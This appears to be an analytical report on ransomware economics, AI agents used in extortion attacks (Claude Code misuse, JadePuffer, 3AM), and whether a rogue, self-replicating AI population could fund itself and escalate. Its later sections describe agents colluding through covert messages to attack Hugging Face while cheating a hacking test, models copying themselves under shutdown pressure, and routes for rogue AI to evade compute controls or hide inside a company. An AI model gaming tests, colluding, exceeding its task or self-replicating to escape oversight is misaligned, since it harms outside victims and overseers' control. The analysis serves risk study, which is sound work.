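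The Cl0p gang's history shows how much money this distrust costs attackers. Since 2021 Cl0p has repeatedly bought or found a zero-day in widely used business software, stolen data from as many of the software's users as possible and tried to extort each of them. The first exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of the first campaign's victims paid, which probably earned the gang tens of millions. Cl0p repeated the method four more times by late 2025, with weaker results. In its latest campaign it had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint hasn't confirmed any payments.

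Cl0p fits the reinvestment explanation better than most gangs. It reached hundreds of large organisations using tools that a poor gang would struggle to afford. Yet repeating the investment did not keep its income growing, because victims had learned that a promise to delete data was worth little. The type of data it stole also affected its income. Cl0p's latest haul was mostly engineering files, whereas ShinyHunters, which steals personal records, averaged about $600,000 per victim in traced payments in 2026.

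If victims won't pay to keep stolen data private, gangs have a reason to go back to locking files, which does more harm to the public. Coveware expects some of them to do so. Sophos' figures suggest this has already begun, with the share of attacks that locked files rising from 50% to 56% in a year.

The role of insurance is less clear. Trent argues that insurance and recovery services have turned extortion into a durable market. GuidePoint says many of its clients have cyber insurance and that this can change their decisions. Only about six of its 29 clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, and the average payment was $321,000, up 34%. Insurance therefore doesn't make payment automatic, but six payments are too few to show whether insured victims pay more often than others.

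Sanctions can make victims less willing to pay a particular gang, as Conti's loss of income after it sided with Russia suggested. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. But a victim often can't tell who will receive the money, and a gang can change its name. Fear of breaking the law may deter some victims from paying, but Britain has little record of enforcement. Its authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

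### Britain's planned ban

On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would go ahead with a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban isn't law yet, but the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill. It also promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026).

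The plan is narrower than the one the Home Office consulted on in January 2025. That version would have made victims outside the banned sectors tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. This requirement is not in the December announcement. Officials had also wanted every victim to report attacks, but only medium and large organisations will have to, within 72 hours and again after 28 days.

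Supporters of the ban expect criminals to leave organizations alone if they aren't allowed to pay. Criminals could lose some income, since 72% of the state and local governments in Sophos' international survey paid, more than in any other sector. But most attackers take whatever access they find, and the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, but a spokesperson did not respond.

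In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, negotiators at the security firm Sygnia said that some criminals might respond to a payment ban with more aggressive threats, and that politically motivated ones wouldn't care. Ireland refused to pay, and its health service still took four months to recover. A ban could still reduce the gangs' income over time, but it will do little for a hospital whose computers an affiliate has already locked, and it removes one way of getting them back.

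### Plateau, decline or pause

Ransomware income looks roughly flat since 2021, with large swings from year to year. The 2025 total will probably end up close to those for 2021 and 2024. Two years below the 2023 peak are not enough to establish a decline, because payments also dropped sharply in 2022 and then set a record the next year.

Ransomware is endemic, but only the income from it has plateaued. Claimed attacks are at a record, so attackers are doing more work for about the same money. Single incidents, such as the one at Jaguar Land Rover, also cause more damage than ever.

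Ransomware gangs took in more than $5 billion from 2020 to 2025 by Chainalysis's count, yet their income was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2020. This is evidence against the reinvestment explanation, because if spending that money reliably bought the means to earn more, income should have risen far above its 2020 level. Reinvestment may have kept income from falling further as victims became harder to extort, but that effect would be much weaker than compounding growth.

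The plateau could still turn out to be a pause in growth. It depends on victims continuing to refuse to pay and on attacks remaining costly enough to limit how many a gang can carry out. Victims would be less likely to refuse if gangs returned to locking files, and cheaper attacks would let each gang carry out more of them. A revised total for 2026 well above $1.2 billion would be good evidence that growth had resumed, while two or three more years below $800 million, after revisions, would make a slow decline much more believable.

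## Extortion attacks carried out by AI agents, 2025–2026

Attacks would become much cheaper if AI could do the work that affiliates and gang employees have done by hand. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the model's commands and returns the results, so the model can choose its next step. Since 2025, criminals have used agents in at least three extortion operations that security researchers have described in detail, but there is no evidence that any of these operations earned money.

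### Claude and the 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that it had banned a criminal who was using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic wrote in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that the campaign had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, so some may have lost nothing. The Japan Times (2025) left out this qualification and reported that all 17 had been affected.

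In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the criminal claimed that the work was authorised security testing, listed preferred methods and explained how to rank targets. Anthropic's reconstruction of the sessions suggests that the criminal also supplied some of the access details and dropped several companies as targets to focus on a government financial institution.

Claude did most of what an affiliate normally does. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, moved through networks and copied files. When its first attempts to hide programs from antivirus software failed, it tried other disguises. It read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's figures and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money from the data, such as selling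 it or blackmailing the people named in it.

The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Anthropic doesn't report any payments. The criminal locked no files, and victims of data theft alone seldom pay. At the 15% rate that Coveware saw among such clients in mid-2026, two or three of the 17 victims would have paid, earning the criminal between $150,000 and $1.5 million in a month.

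Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reports. That fairly describes the technical work, but the criminal started the operation, wrote the instructions and decided which victims to concentrate on.

### JadePuffer's first attack

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from start to finish, and named the attacker JadePuffer. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) bases this assessment on more than 600 separate pieces of code that the agent ran.

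The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, and searched the server for passwords, cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to commercial AI services. Its real target was an unnamed organisation's database server, where it logged in with the main administrator's password. It then used weaknesses that had been public for years to take over the service that held the organisation's software settings. It encrypted 1,342 of these settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

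The agent recovered quickly from its mistakes. It created an administrator account for itself but couldn't log in. It tested two possible causes, and 31 seconds after the failed login it submitted a program that deleted the account and recreated it correctly. The next login worked. Later, when a command to delete a database failed, the agent identified the reason and worked around it.

Comments in the code also explained each step and picked out the databases with the highest expected return. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once. Together with the speed of the corrections, the comments are good evidence that a model was writing the code and reacting to the results. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it can't tell whether a person was watching and occasionally stepping in.

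### What the person did, and whether paying would have helped

Michael Clark, Sysdig's senior director of threat research, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. He was correcting some news coverage that had described the attack as free of human oversight.

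A person probably supplied the database password as well. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which carries the opening of a TechCrunch article, reports that someone obtained the password in an earlier break-in and gave it to the operation. Clark was more cautious in the original account, saying that Sysdig had not seen the agent steal the password from the victim and that its origin was unknown. The earlier break-in is therefore a reasonable inference.

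CyberScoop reported that several AI models had taken part, because the agent had collected keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to Silicon Canals, Clark later told TechCrunch that the agent had simply stolen those keys. Sysdig could not identify the model that ran the agent.

The victim could not have recovered its data by paying. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it anywhere. It also deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already copied them to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of any copies.

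A ransom might not have reached the criminal. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address works and has received about 46 bitcoins, but that is poor evidence of ransom income because the address is so widely published. Sysdig couldn't tell whether the criminal controlled the address.

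Mistakes like these hurt criminals' business, because victims have less reason to pay if they hear that the keys don't exist. The security firm ZeroFox considered autonomous agents' code unreliable and likely to lead to failed extortion demands. In the first half of 2026, it saw many criminal chatbots and stolen AI accounts for sale, but no ready-made kits for attacks by agents.

### JadePuffer's second attack

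JadePuffer had fixed the lost-key problem within a month. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported on 20 July that the attacker had returned to the same Langflow server with purpose-built ransomware called ENCFORGE. It uses the standard public-key design, so the holder of the private key can unlock the files. The new ransom note gave the same email address as the old one.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including formats that store trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000. Sysdig saw no sign of data theft and no leak site, so a victim with good backups would have little reason to pay.

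The agent couldn't download the ransomware to the part of the server it had broken into, so it looked for another way to run the program on the underlying machine. It wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, each correcting a fault in the previous one, until one worked.

A label in the agent's commands suggests that the operator was tracking several targets, but Sysdig disclosed no other victims, according to The Hacker News (2026). The second attack may not have had a real victim. The Langflow server was probably a decoy for studying attackers, since Clark mentions text planted for the agent to find and a "jail" where Sysdig logged the files the agent took.

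Clark thinks the new software, ENCFORGE, is consistent with an operator "investing in reusable infrastructure between campaigns". The first attack had probably earned nothing, so any money spent developing ENCFORGE most likely came from somewhere else. Its design is still a clear improvement, and the attacker had it ready in less than a month with no known ransom income.

### The 3AM attack on British schools

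In September 2026 an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware service that dates from 2023, attacked a group of schools in the United Kingdom. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation by the security company Bitdefender, Baciu describes a hybrid attack in which a person did some parts manually and an AI agent apparently did others.

Baciu infers, mainly from the timing of the commands, that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later, changed one detail 49 seconds after that, and completely rewrote it 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite. Over nine retries, the gap between attempts stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the command had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes.

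The attacker also sent the schools' backup software some commands with settings that don't match the manufacturer's documentation, as if working from memory. This mistake is typical of language models. There were also numbered drafts of the same script.

This evidence is weaker than Sysdig's. Bitdefender couldn't examine the computer the attacker worked from, so it doesn't know which model was involved or whether a person was copying text back and forth between the model and the schools' network. The person may have done much more than set goals.

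Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that the attacker began on 10 September by taking stored passwords from the backup system. The attacker later created two administrator accounts and stole 40 financial files. On 19 September, the attacker linked the schools' separate networks in about three hours, gaining access to 50 machines, and encrypted 37 of them.

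Linking the networks is repetitive work in which one wrong setting stops everything, and Bitdefender considers it the clearest example of the hybrid approach. Its researchers could not determine how the attacker first got in, and it is unclear whether the schools paid. The researchers expect more hybrid attacks in 2027 because the approach saves attackers work. But they found that nothing the model did "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have".

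### Which jobs agents do now

| Job | Claude case, 2025 | JadePuffer's first attack, 2026 | 3AM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Person, using Claude's scans | Person | Probably a person |
| Getting in | Claude, probably with some supplied access | Agent, with a supplied password for the database | Unknown |
| Moving through the network | Claude | Agent | Person and probably a model |
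| Providing the malicious software | Claude | Agent | The 3AM service |
| Writing the ransom note | Claude | Agent | Unknown |
| Evidence of payment | None | None | None |

In the first two cases, AI replaced several kinds of specialist. Conti paid staff to hide its malware from antivirus software and to research victims' finances, and Claude did both jobs for one criminal. Agents also did the skilled break-in work that affiliates do. Anthropic found that people with little technical skill had used AI to develop ransomware, so programmers are becoming easier to replace too.

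None of these cases shows an agent replacing ransomware affiliates, which could save an operator a great deal of money because affiliates keep most of each ransom. The 3AM affiliate seems to have used AI to speed up their own work, and the other two attackers have no known connection to a ransomware service.

Agents didn't replace everyone who sells to ransomware gangs. JadePuffer used old, public flaws, so its agent didn't need researchers to look for new ones, as Conti's did. If someone obtained the database password in an earlier break-in, that person did much the same job as an initial-access broker.

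People also decided to carry out the attacks and arranged what the agents needed. The evidence for this is clearest for JadePuffer, where Sysdig established that a person provided the servers and chose the victim. There is no sign in any of the three cases that an agent negotiated with a victim or laundered a ransom. Those jobs may be hard to automate, or the attacks may never have got that far.

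How much this human work limits the number of attacks is disputed. Geoff McDonald, a researcher at Microsoft, warned that extortion campaigns now depend mainly on the attacker's budget and that one attacker might run thousands or tens of thousands at once. Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article, points out that this is hard to reconcile with Clark's account. If someone has to pick each victim, set up servers and find a password, that work limits how many attacks can run. The objection holds for JadePuffer's first attack but may not hold for long, because Claude was already finding thousands of possible ways into networks in 2025 and a criminal can reuse the same servers.

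In all three operations, human criminals used AI agents as tools. The agents had a lot of freedom in how they carried out the attacks, but there is no sign that any of them escaped its user's control or kept money of its own.

Skill has become much cheaper for those criminals. Clark told CyberScoop that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent", and an attacker who uses someone else's stolen AI account pays almost nothing. This weakens the argument that gangs become more capable mainly by reinvesting ransoms. A gang gains less by saving ransoms to hire specialists if a newcomer with no ransom income can get much of the same work from an agent.

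## Whether a rogue AI population with income would escalate the same way

The main ransomware cases compare like this on the four links of the reinvestment explanation:

| Case | Income above costs | Surplus went back in | Bought capacity it lacked | Capacity opened bigger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLocker | Yes | No sign | No sign | No, it kept charging small ransoms |
| SamSam | Yes | A little, on servers and logins | Perhaps some speed | No, it hit hospitals before its first known purchases |
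| REvil | Yes | Yes, on recruits and code | Possibly | Weak evidence, since it hit Travelex first |
| Ryuk and Conti | Yes | Yes, perhaps a quarter of the core's income | Some | Weak evidence, since Ryuk had already hit hospitals and cities |
| DarkSide | Yes | Yes, mostly on ways to pressure victims | Little | No, one password let the attackers into Colonial |
| BlackCat | Yes | No, the operators kept a $22 million ransom and quit | No sign | No, it dropped a rule against attacking hospitals |
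| LockBit | Yes | Partly, with a lot left unspent | A new version of its software | No, it never regained its affiliates |
| Cl0p | Yes | Probably, on zero-days | Yes | Partly, it reached hundreds of large organisations |

Every gang in the table made money easily, but hardly any needed that money to reach a hospital or a pipeline, because cheap methods already worked. Cl0p comes closest to completing the chain from income to infrastructure attacks, but it mostly stole data and didn't shut down services the public depended on.

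Weak passwords and unpatched servers would be as useful to a rogue AI population as they were to SamSam's two operators, but nobody has shown that such a population could earn more than it costs to run.

### How close current AI is to supporting itself

A rogue AI population has to pay for its computing power unless it steals it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for such a population to last. Its expected revenue has to cover its costs, including running the model, renting servers and failed attempts, and it has to start new copies faster than anyone takes the old ones down.

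No known population meets both conditions. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that agents had already broken into outside systems and broken out of their test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

Researchers first tested the necessary skills separately. RepliBench, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2025, has 20 kinds of task, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud server. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. But the tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed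 at the real versions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models still couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the steps in a row. An agent was given a single prompt and the address of a server running a web application with one deliberate flaw. It had to find the flaw, use it to steal login details, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto the server, and get the copy to answer questions.

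The Claude and GPT models were copying Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, because they have no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but its successor GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. Three Qwen models also copied themselves, in 13% to 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all its runs.

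In one test, one of the smaller Qwen models spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It exploited a different flaw at each step, and each new copy launched the next attack. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

These servers were much easier targets than real ones because they had no defences, they already had the powerful graphics chips (GPUs) that AI models run on, and the agent knew where to look. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet would probably be the main bottleneck. But newer models have come out since, so the success rates probably understate what current agents could do in the same test.

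A population can also succeed where individual members fail. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) in an isolated network. Individual break-ins often failed, but other copies kept trying the difficult machines until one got in. The worm's model needed only one GPU.

There is much less evidence that agents can earn enough to support themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved quickly since then, so that figure is probably far too low for today's agents. Air and colleagues quote an estimate that the length of the tasks agents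 can finish doubles roughly every four months.

An agent would need little money to keep running. Renting a GPU that can run one of the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent's $200 would just about have paid for one copy at the lower price, if that copy could have done the same work and earned as much every week, though neither is likely. But an agent that could make a few hundred dollars a week from petty fraud could cover the rental.

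Agents can also use other people's computers. In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency, which combines stolen computing power with a source of income. But if a criminal collects the coins, the agent is a tool, as JadePuffer's was, and not part of a rogue population.

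### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents cooperated on a much larger scale than in any of these tests, without earning anything. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated.

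The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company which hosts AI models and data.

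The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked. They believed it would check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents weren't after money, and most weren't after the answers, since within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task.

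OpenAI was paying for almost all of the agents' computing power, though they got a little by running code on a server that someone else had rented from a cloud company. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified in the attack. A population that paid for its own computing power could have carried on.

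The attack shows that agents can become more capable very quickly without any income, though it wasn't escalation in the sense used for ransomware, because it didn't harm the public the way a hospital shutdown does. In about three days, the agents went from asking each other for help to running code on an outside company's servers. They organised themselves by dividing up the work and sharing what they found, whereas Conti needed a payroll to organise people on a much smaller scale. METR thinks that agents of similar ability working alone probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones.

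### How reinvestment would affect growth

Suppose that a rogue population does have an income. A simple rule shows how fast it would grow:

Monthly growth = s(y − c) − d

Here y is the population's monthly income, c is its running cost and d is what it loses to suppression, all as shares of its existing capacity. The term s is the share of the surplus that it reinvests.

With y = 0.30, c = 0.20 and d = 0.05, a population whose capacity would cost $1 million to rebuild earns $300,000 a month and spends $200,000 on running costs, leaving a surplus of $100,000. It also loses $50,000 worth of capacity a month to takedowns. If it reinvests 40% of the surplus, it adds only $40,000 of capacity, so it shrinks by 1% a month. If it reinvests 90%, it grows by 4% a month and doubles in about 18 months.

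These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for a rogue AI population. In this example the population has to reinvest more than half of its surplus to grow. (Conti's quarter was a share of the core group's income, not of its surplus, so it isn't an estimate of s.)

If income halves, y falls to 0.15 and no longer covers running costs. The population loses 5% of its capacity a month to the shortfall and another 5% to suppression. Because there is no surplus to reinvest, it shrinks by 10% a month whatever s is, and loses half its capacity in less than seven months.

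Suppression alone has less effect in this example. Doubling d to 0.10 turns 4% growth into a 1% decline, and at that rate the population would take almost six years to halve.

Ransomware gangs have survived a large fall in the share of victims who pay, probably because they have few unavoidable bills. An AI population that rents its computers would be more vulnerable to a month of low income.

How much a rogue population would reinvest depends on who controls the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps what it earns, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that benefit the developer to appear first. Money that goes to a developer doesn't buy more copies, so s could start well below 1. Strictly, a population is not rogue while its developer can still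 control it by emptying the shared wallet, but it could become rogue if the developer lost the keys or lost interest.

The rule also assumes that the rates stay constant. They probably wouldn't for long, because as the population grew, its members would compete for the same victims or freelance jobs and attract more police attention. Ransomware's income levelled off too, so a doubling time of 18 months is a poor guide to growth over ten years.

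### Choosing targets

A population that grows won't necessarily attack hospitals or pipelines. Its choice of targets also depends on who bears the cost of a crackdown.

Consider a $5 million ransom that the victim will pay with a probability of 0.4. On average it brings in $2 million, and the attack costs $0.1 million, which leaves $1.9 million. The attack also risks provoking governments into a crackdown, with an expected cost of $5 million to everyone in the business put together. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

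An affiliate who bears 5% of the crackdown's cost loses $0.25 million to it and still comes out $1.65 million ahead, while a single group that bears all of it ends up $3.1 million worse off. Anyone who bears less than 38% of the cost has a reason to attack. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, some of the losses fell on gangs that had nothing to do with it, which lost the forums where they recruited.

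Rogue agents with separate wallets and no way to restrain each other would be in the same position as ransomware affiliates. Each would gain from attacking a hospital even if the attack led governments to hunt down all the others. A population that shared its money, or at least its plans, would have a reason to hold back. Uncoordinated agents may therefore escalate where a coordinated population of the same size would not.

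The Hugging Face agents suggest that AI agents can coordinate well enough for this to matter. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Recruiters among them looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents "didn't free ride". The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for managing shared equipment, though these didn't always work and some disputes turned into open conflict.

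But those agents used their coordination to attack. Of the 533 who had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that attacking was unethical and outside their task. They wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful to the group. A coordinated population will hold back only if it expects a crackdown and cares about surviving one, and agents whose runs were about to end anyway had little to lose.

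A criminal group may refrain from attacks it is able to carry out, as BlackCat's turn to hospitals showed. A quiet rogue AI population might similarly already be able to do serious harm but hold back to avoid attention, so a record of only petty fraud would be weak evidence that it couldn't do worse.

This kind of restraint could also end suddenly. Suppose the population spreads until a crackdown would cost it only $1.5 million on average. The same ransom would then leave the whole group $0.4 million better off, even if it had become no more skilled at breaking into networks. In this case reinvestment would lead to escalation after all, because the money would have bought safety from the consequences of attacking.

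### How an AI population would differ from a gang

A gang like Conti has to recruit and pay its staff, but an AI population could copy an agent that already works, which took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests. This would remove much of the need for a payroll. A shortage of staff wasn't what kept gangs away from hospitals, but a population that can copy itself would carry out many more attacks, and some would reach important victims by chance.

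Copies may not all work equally well. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, again leaving out refusals. The servers had different flaws, so this doesn't prove that copies get worse with each generation. At the third step the model refused in 327 of 421 runs, which would be a serious handicap for a population trying to spread, but people can train refusals out of a downloadable model. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses, so a defence that works against one copy may work against many.

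Agents also don't need luxuries, and they don't retire the way GandCrab's operators claimed to. If agents spent nothing on themselves, they could reinvest a larger share of their surplus than any gang has. But this assumes that they want to grow. An agent might instead hoard its money or spend it on whatever task someone originally gave it.

The evidence on whether agents are inclined to spread is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. They also report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harder version of the first test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service the agent is supposed to maintain. An agent in that position might copy itself only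 to keep the service running.

Selection could matter more than what most agents want. If copies differ and pass their habits on, those that reinvest more will leave more copies and eventually make up most of the population. That would raise s even if very few agents reinvested much at first. Selection could also fail, because most changes to a working program make it worse and a small population can die out before a better version appears.

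A rogue AI population might not find a government that would tolerate it as Russia has tolerated ransomware gangs, since it could harm people in every country and would have no home country to avoid attacking. Some state might still shelter one to use against its rivals. But a rogue population would need such protection less than a gang does, because police can't arrest a program and deleting the copies in one country leaves the others running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, points out that no authority could enforce a shutdown everywhere once a population had spread.

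Victims might refuse to pay an AI, especially if they have heard that paying JadePuffer would not have recovered the files. Governments could also ban payments to rogue AI, but an agent could pose as a human gang. Banning exchanges and hosting companies from serving rogue AI would work better, because they could look for patterns across many customers.

Courts would also have trouble holding anyone responsible. They currently look to the people who build or run an AI system, and after several generations of copies there may be no obvious person to blame. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal duties to the agent's assets, so that courts could freeze or seize its funds. That would directly reduce its income, which looks like a good target under the growth rule. But only someone with the keys can move money out of a cryptocurrency wallet, so in practice authorities would have to intercept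 it at an exchange or wherever the agent tried to spend it.

Rogue AIs might earn some of their income from work such as freelance programming rather than from victims. An agent with satisfied customers has no reason to reveal what it is, whereas a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. Such a population would be harder to find than a gang and would do less harm while it stayed honest. Qu and colleagues warn that it might not stay honest, since an agent trying to maximise revenue could discover that fraud pays better.

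Defenders also have AI, and far more computing power to run it on. A spreading population leaves traces such as very large file transfers and unexplained GPU use. But defenders are currently slow. Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes that a copy takes with the 10 days that companies typically needed to detect an intruder, according to 2024 figures. Automated monitoring could close much of that gap, but companies with small budgets, including many hospitals, will be the last to get it. The Hugging Face investigators also had to hand most of their analysis to AI agents and found them "often-unreliable", even with about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

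The need to pay for computing power is the difference from ransomware gangs most likely to hold a rogue AI population back. A gang that has lost its income can wait, but an agent on a rented server is shut down when it stops paying. It could prepare by storing its files cheaply and arranging for a small program to restart it later, but it couldn't earn anything in the meantime.

### Whether anyone could cut off the computing power

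Few people expect governments to stop criminals from making money online. Ransomware has survived a decade of police work, and AI agents could also commit many kinds of fraud. People disagree mainly about what would happen when a rogue AI population tried to spend the money.

The optimistic argument is that computing power is easier to control than crime. An agent can defraud people anywhere, but it has to rent GPUs from a limited number of suppliers, who could check customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. The most capable models run only on their developers' systems, and the developers can close an agent's account. As a population grows, it has to buy more computing power, which makes it easier to notice. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for automated systems that set up servers in unusual ways, and making it harder for them to set up servers without a person involved.

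Organisations that deploy agents could also limit the damage in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping how many agents can run and how much they can spend in total. Such limits only work before the agents escape, and a careless or malicious owner won't set them.

Huge numbers of GPUs are already untracked, including those in gaming computers. An agent with money could pay people to buy GPUs in shops, or to set up a company that rents them on its behalf. Some suppliers ask few questions, and others take cryptocurrency. If a population were divided into small groups, each with its own accounts and suppliers, it would be hard to find every group. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control would make such agents rarer but would not rule them out.

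The hardware an agent needs is also getting cheaper. Both of the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves can run on a high-end consumer graphics card. They are less capable than the best models, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that a rogue frontier model would probably need much more hardware. Strict licensing of data centres could therefore keep the most dangerous models from spreading but do little about weaker ones.

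Controls on computing power would probably keep a rogue population small, but eliminating it this way would be hard. The controls raise the running cost c and the losses d in the growth rule. If c rises above income, the population shrinks however careful it is with money. Some copies might still survive where they can run on stolen computing power for free.

The size of the population matters because legitimate companies and governments have far more computing power than any rogue agents could expect to get. A rogue population would struggle to train better models of its own while large companies were spending billions on theirs. Defenders would probably gain any new skill before it did. AI companies seem to have found this argument persuasive. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI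 stopped treating it as a reason to delay a release. Both decisions came before the Hugging Face break-in.

The advantage of legitimate developers could shrink if governments decided to slow AI development, because rogue agents would ignore limits that companies would at least partly obey. Each month of the slowdown would help the agents catch up, which could make it harder to maintain. But governments that could enforce a slowdown on the largest companies could probably also restrict the supply of GPUs to everyone else. Some of the problem would remain, because a few hundred scattered machines would be much harder to find than a large data centre.

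*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes how a rogue AI might get servers without paying for them. In the story, a company's safety team concludes that its model, Agent-2, could probably survive an escape by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The scenario leaves open how well it would do after the first few weeks. It isn't evidence that this will happen, but it identifies a gap in the optimistic argument, because checks on customers don't stop an agent from using a server it has broken into. Air and colleagues have since demonstrated each part of that route except finding the servers and staying hidden, though only against easy targets.

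A rogue population might not have to leave the AI company. After the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra predicted in August 2026 that within six months agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company. This is a prediction about capability, and agents might not try. If they did, the company would unknowingly pay for their electricity and GPUs, so they would need neither income nor a cloud provider. But the company would own the machines and could switch them off if someone there noticed the missing computing power.
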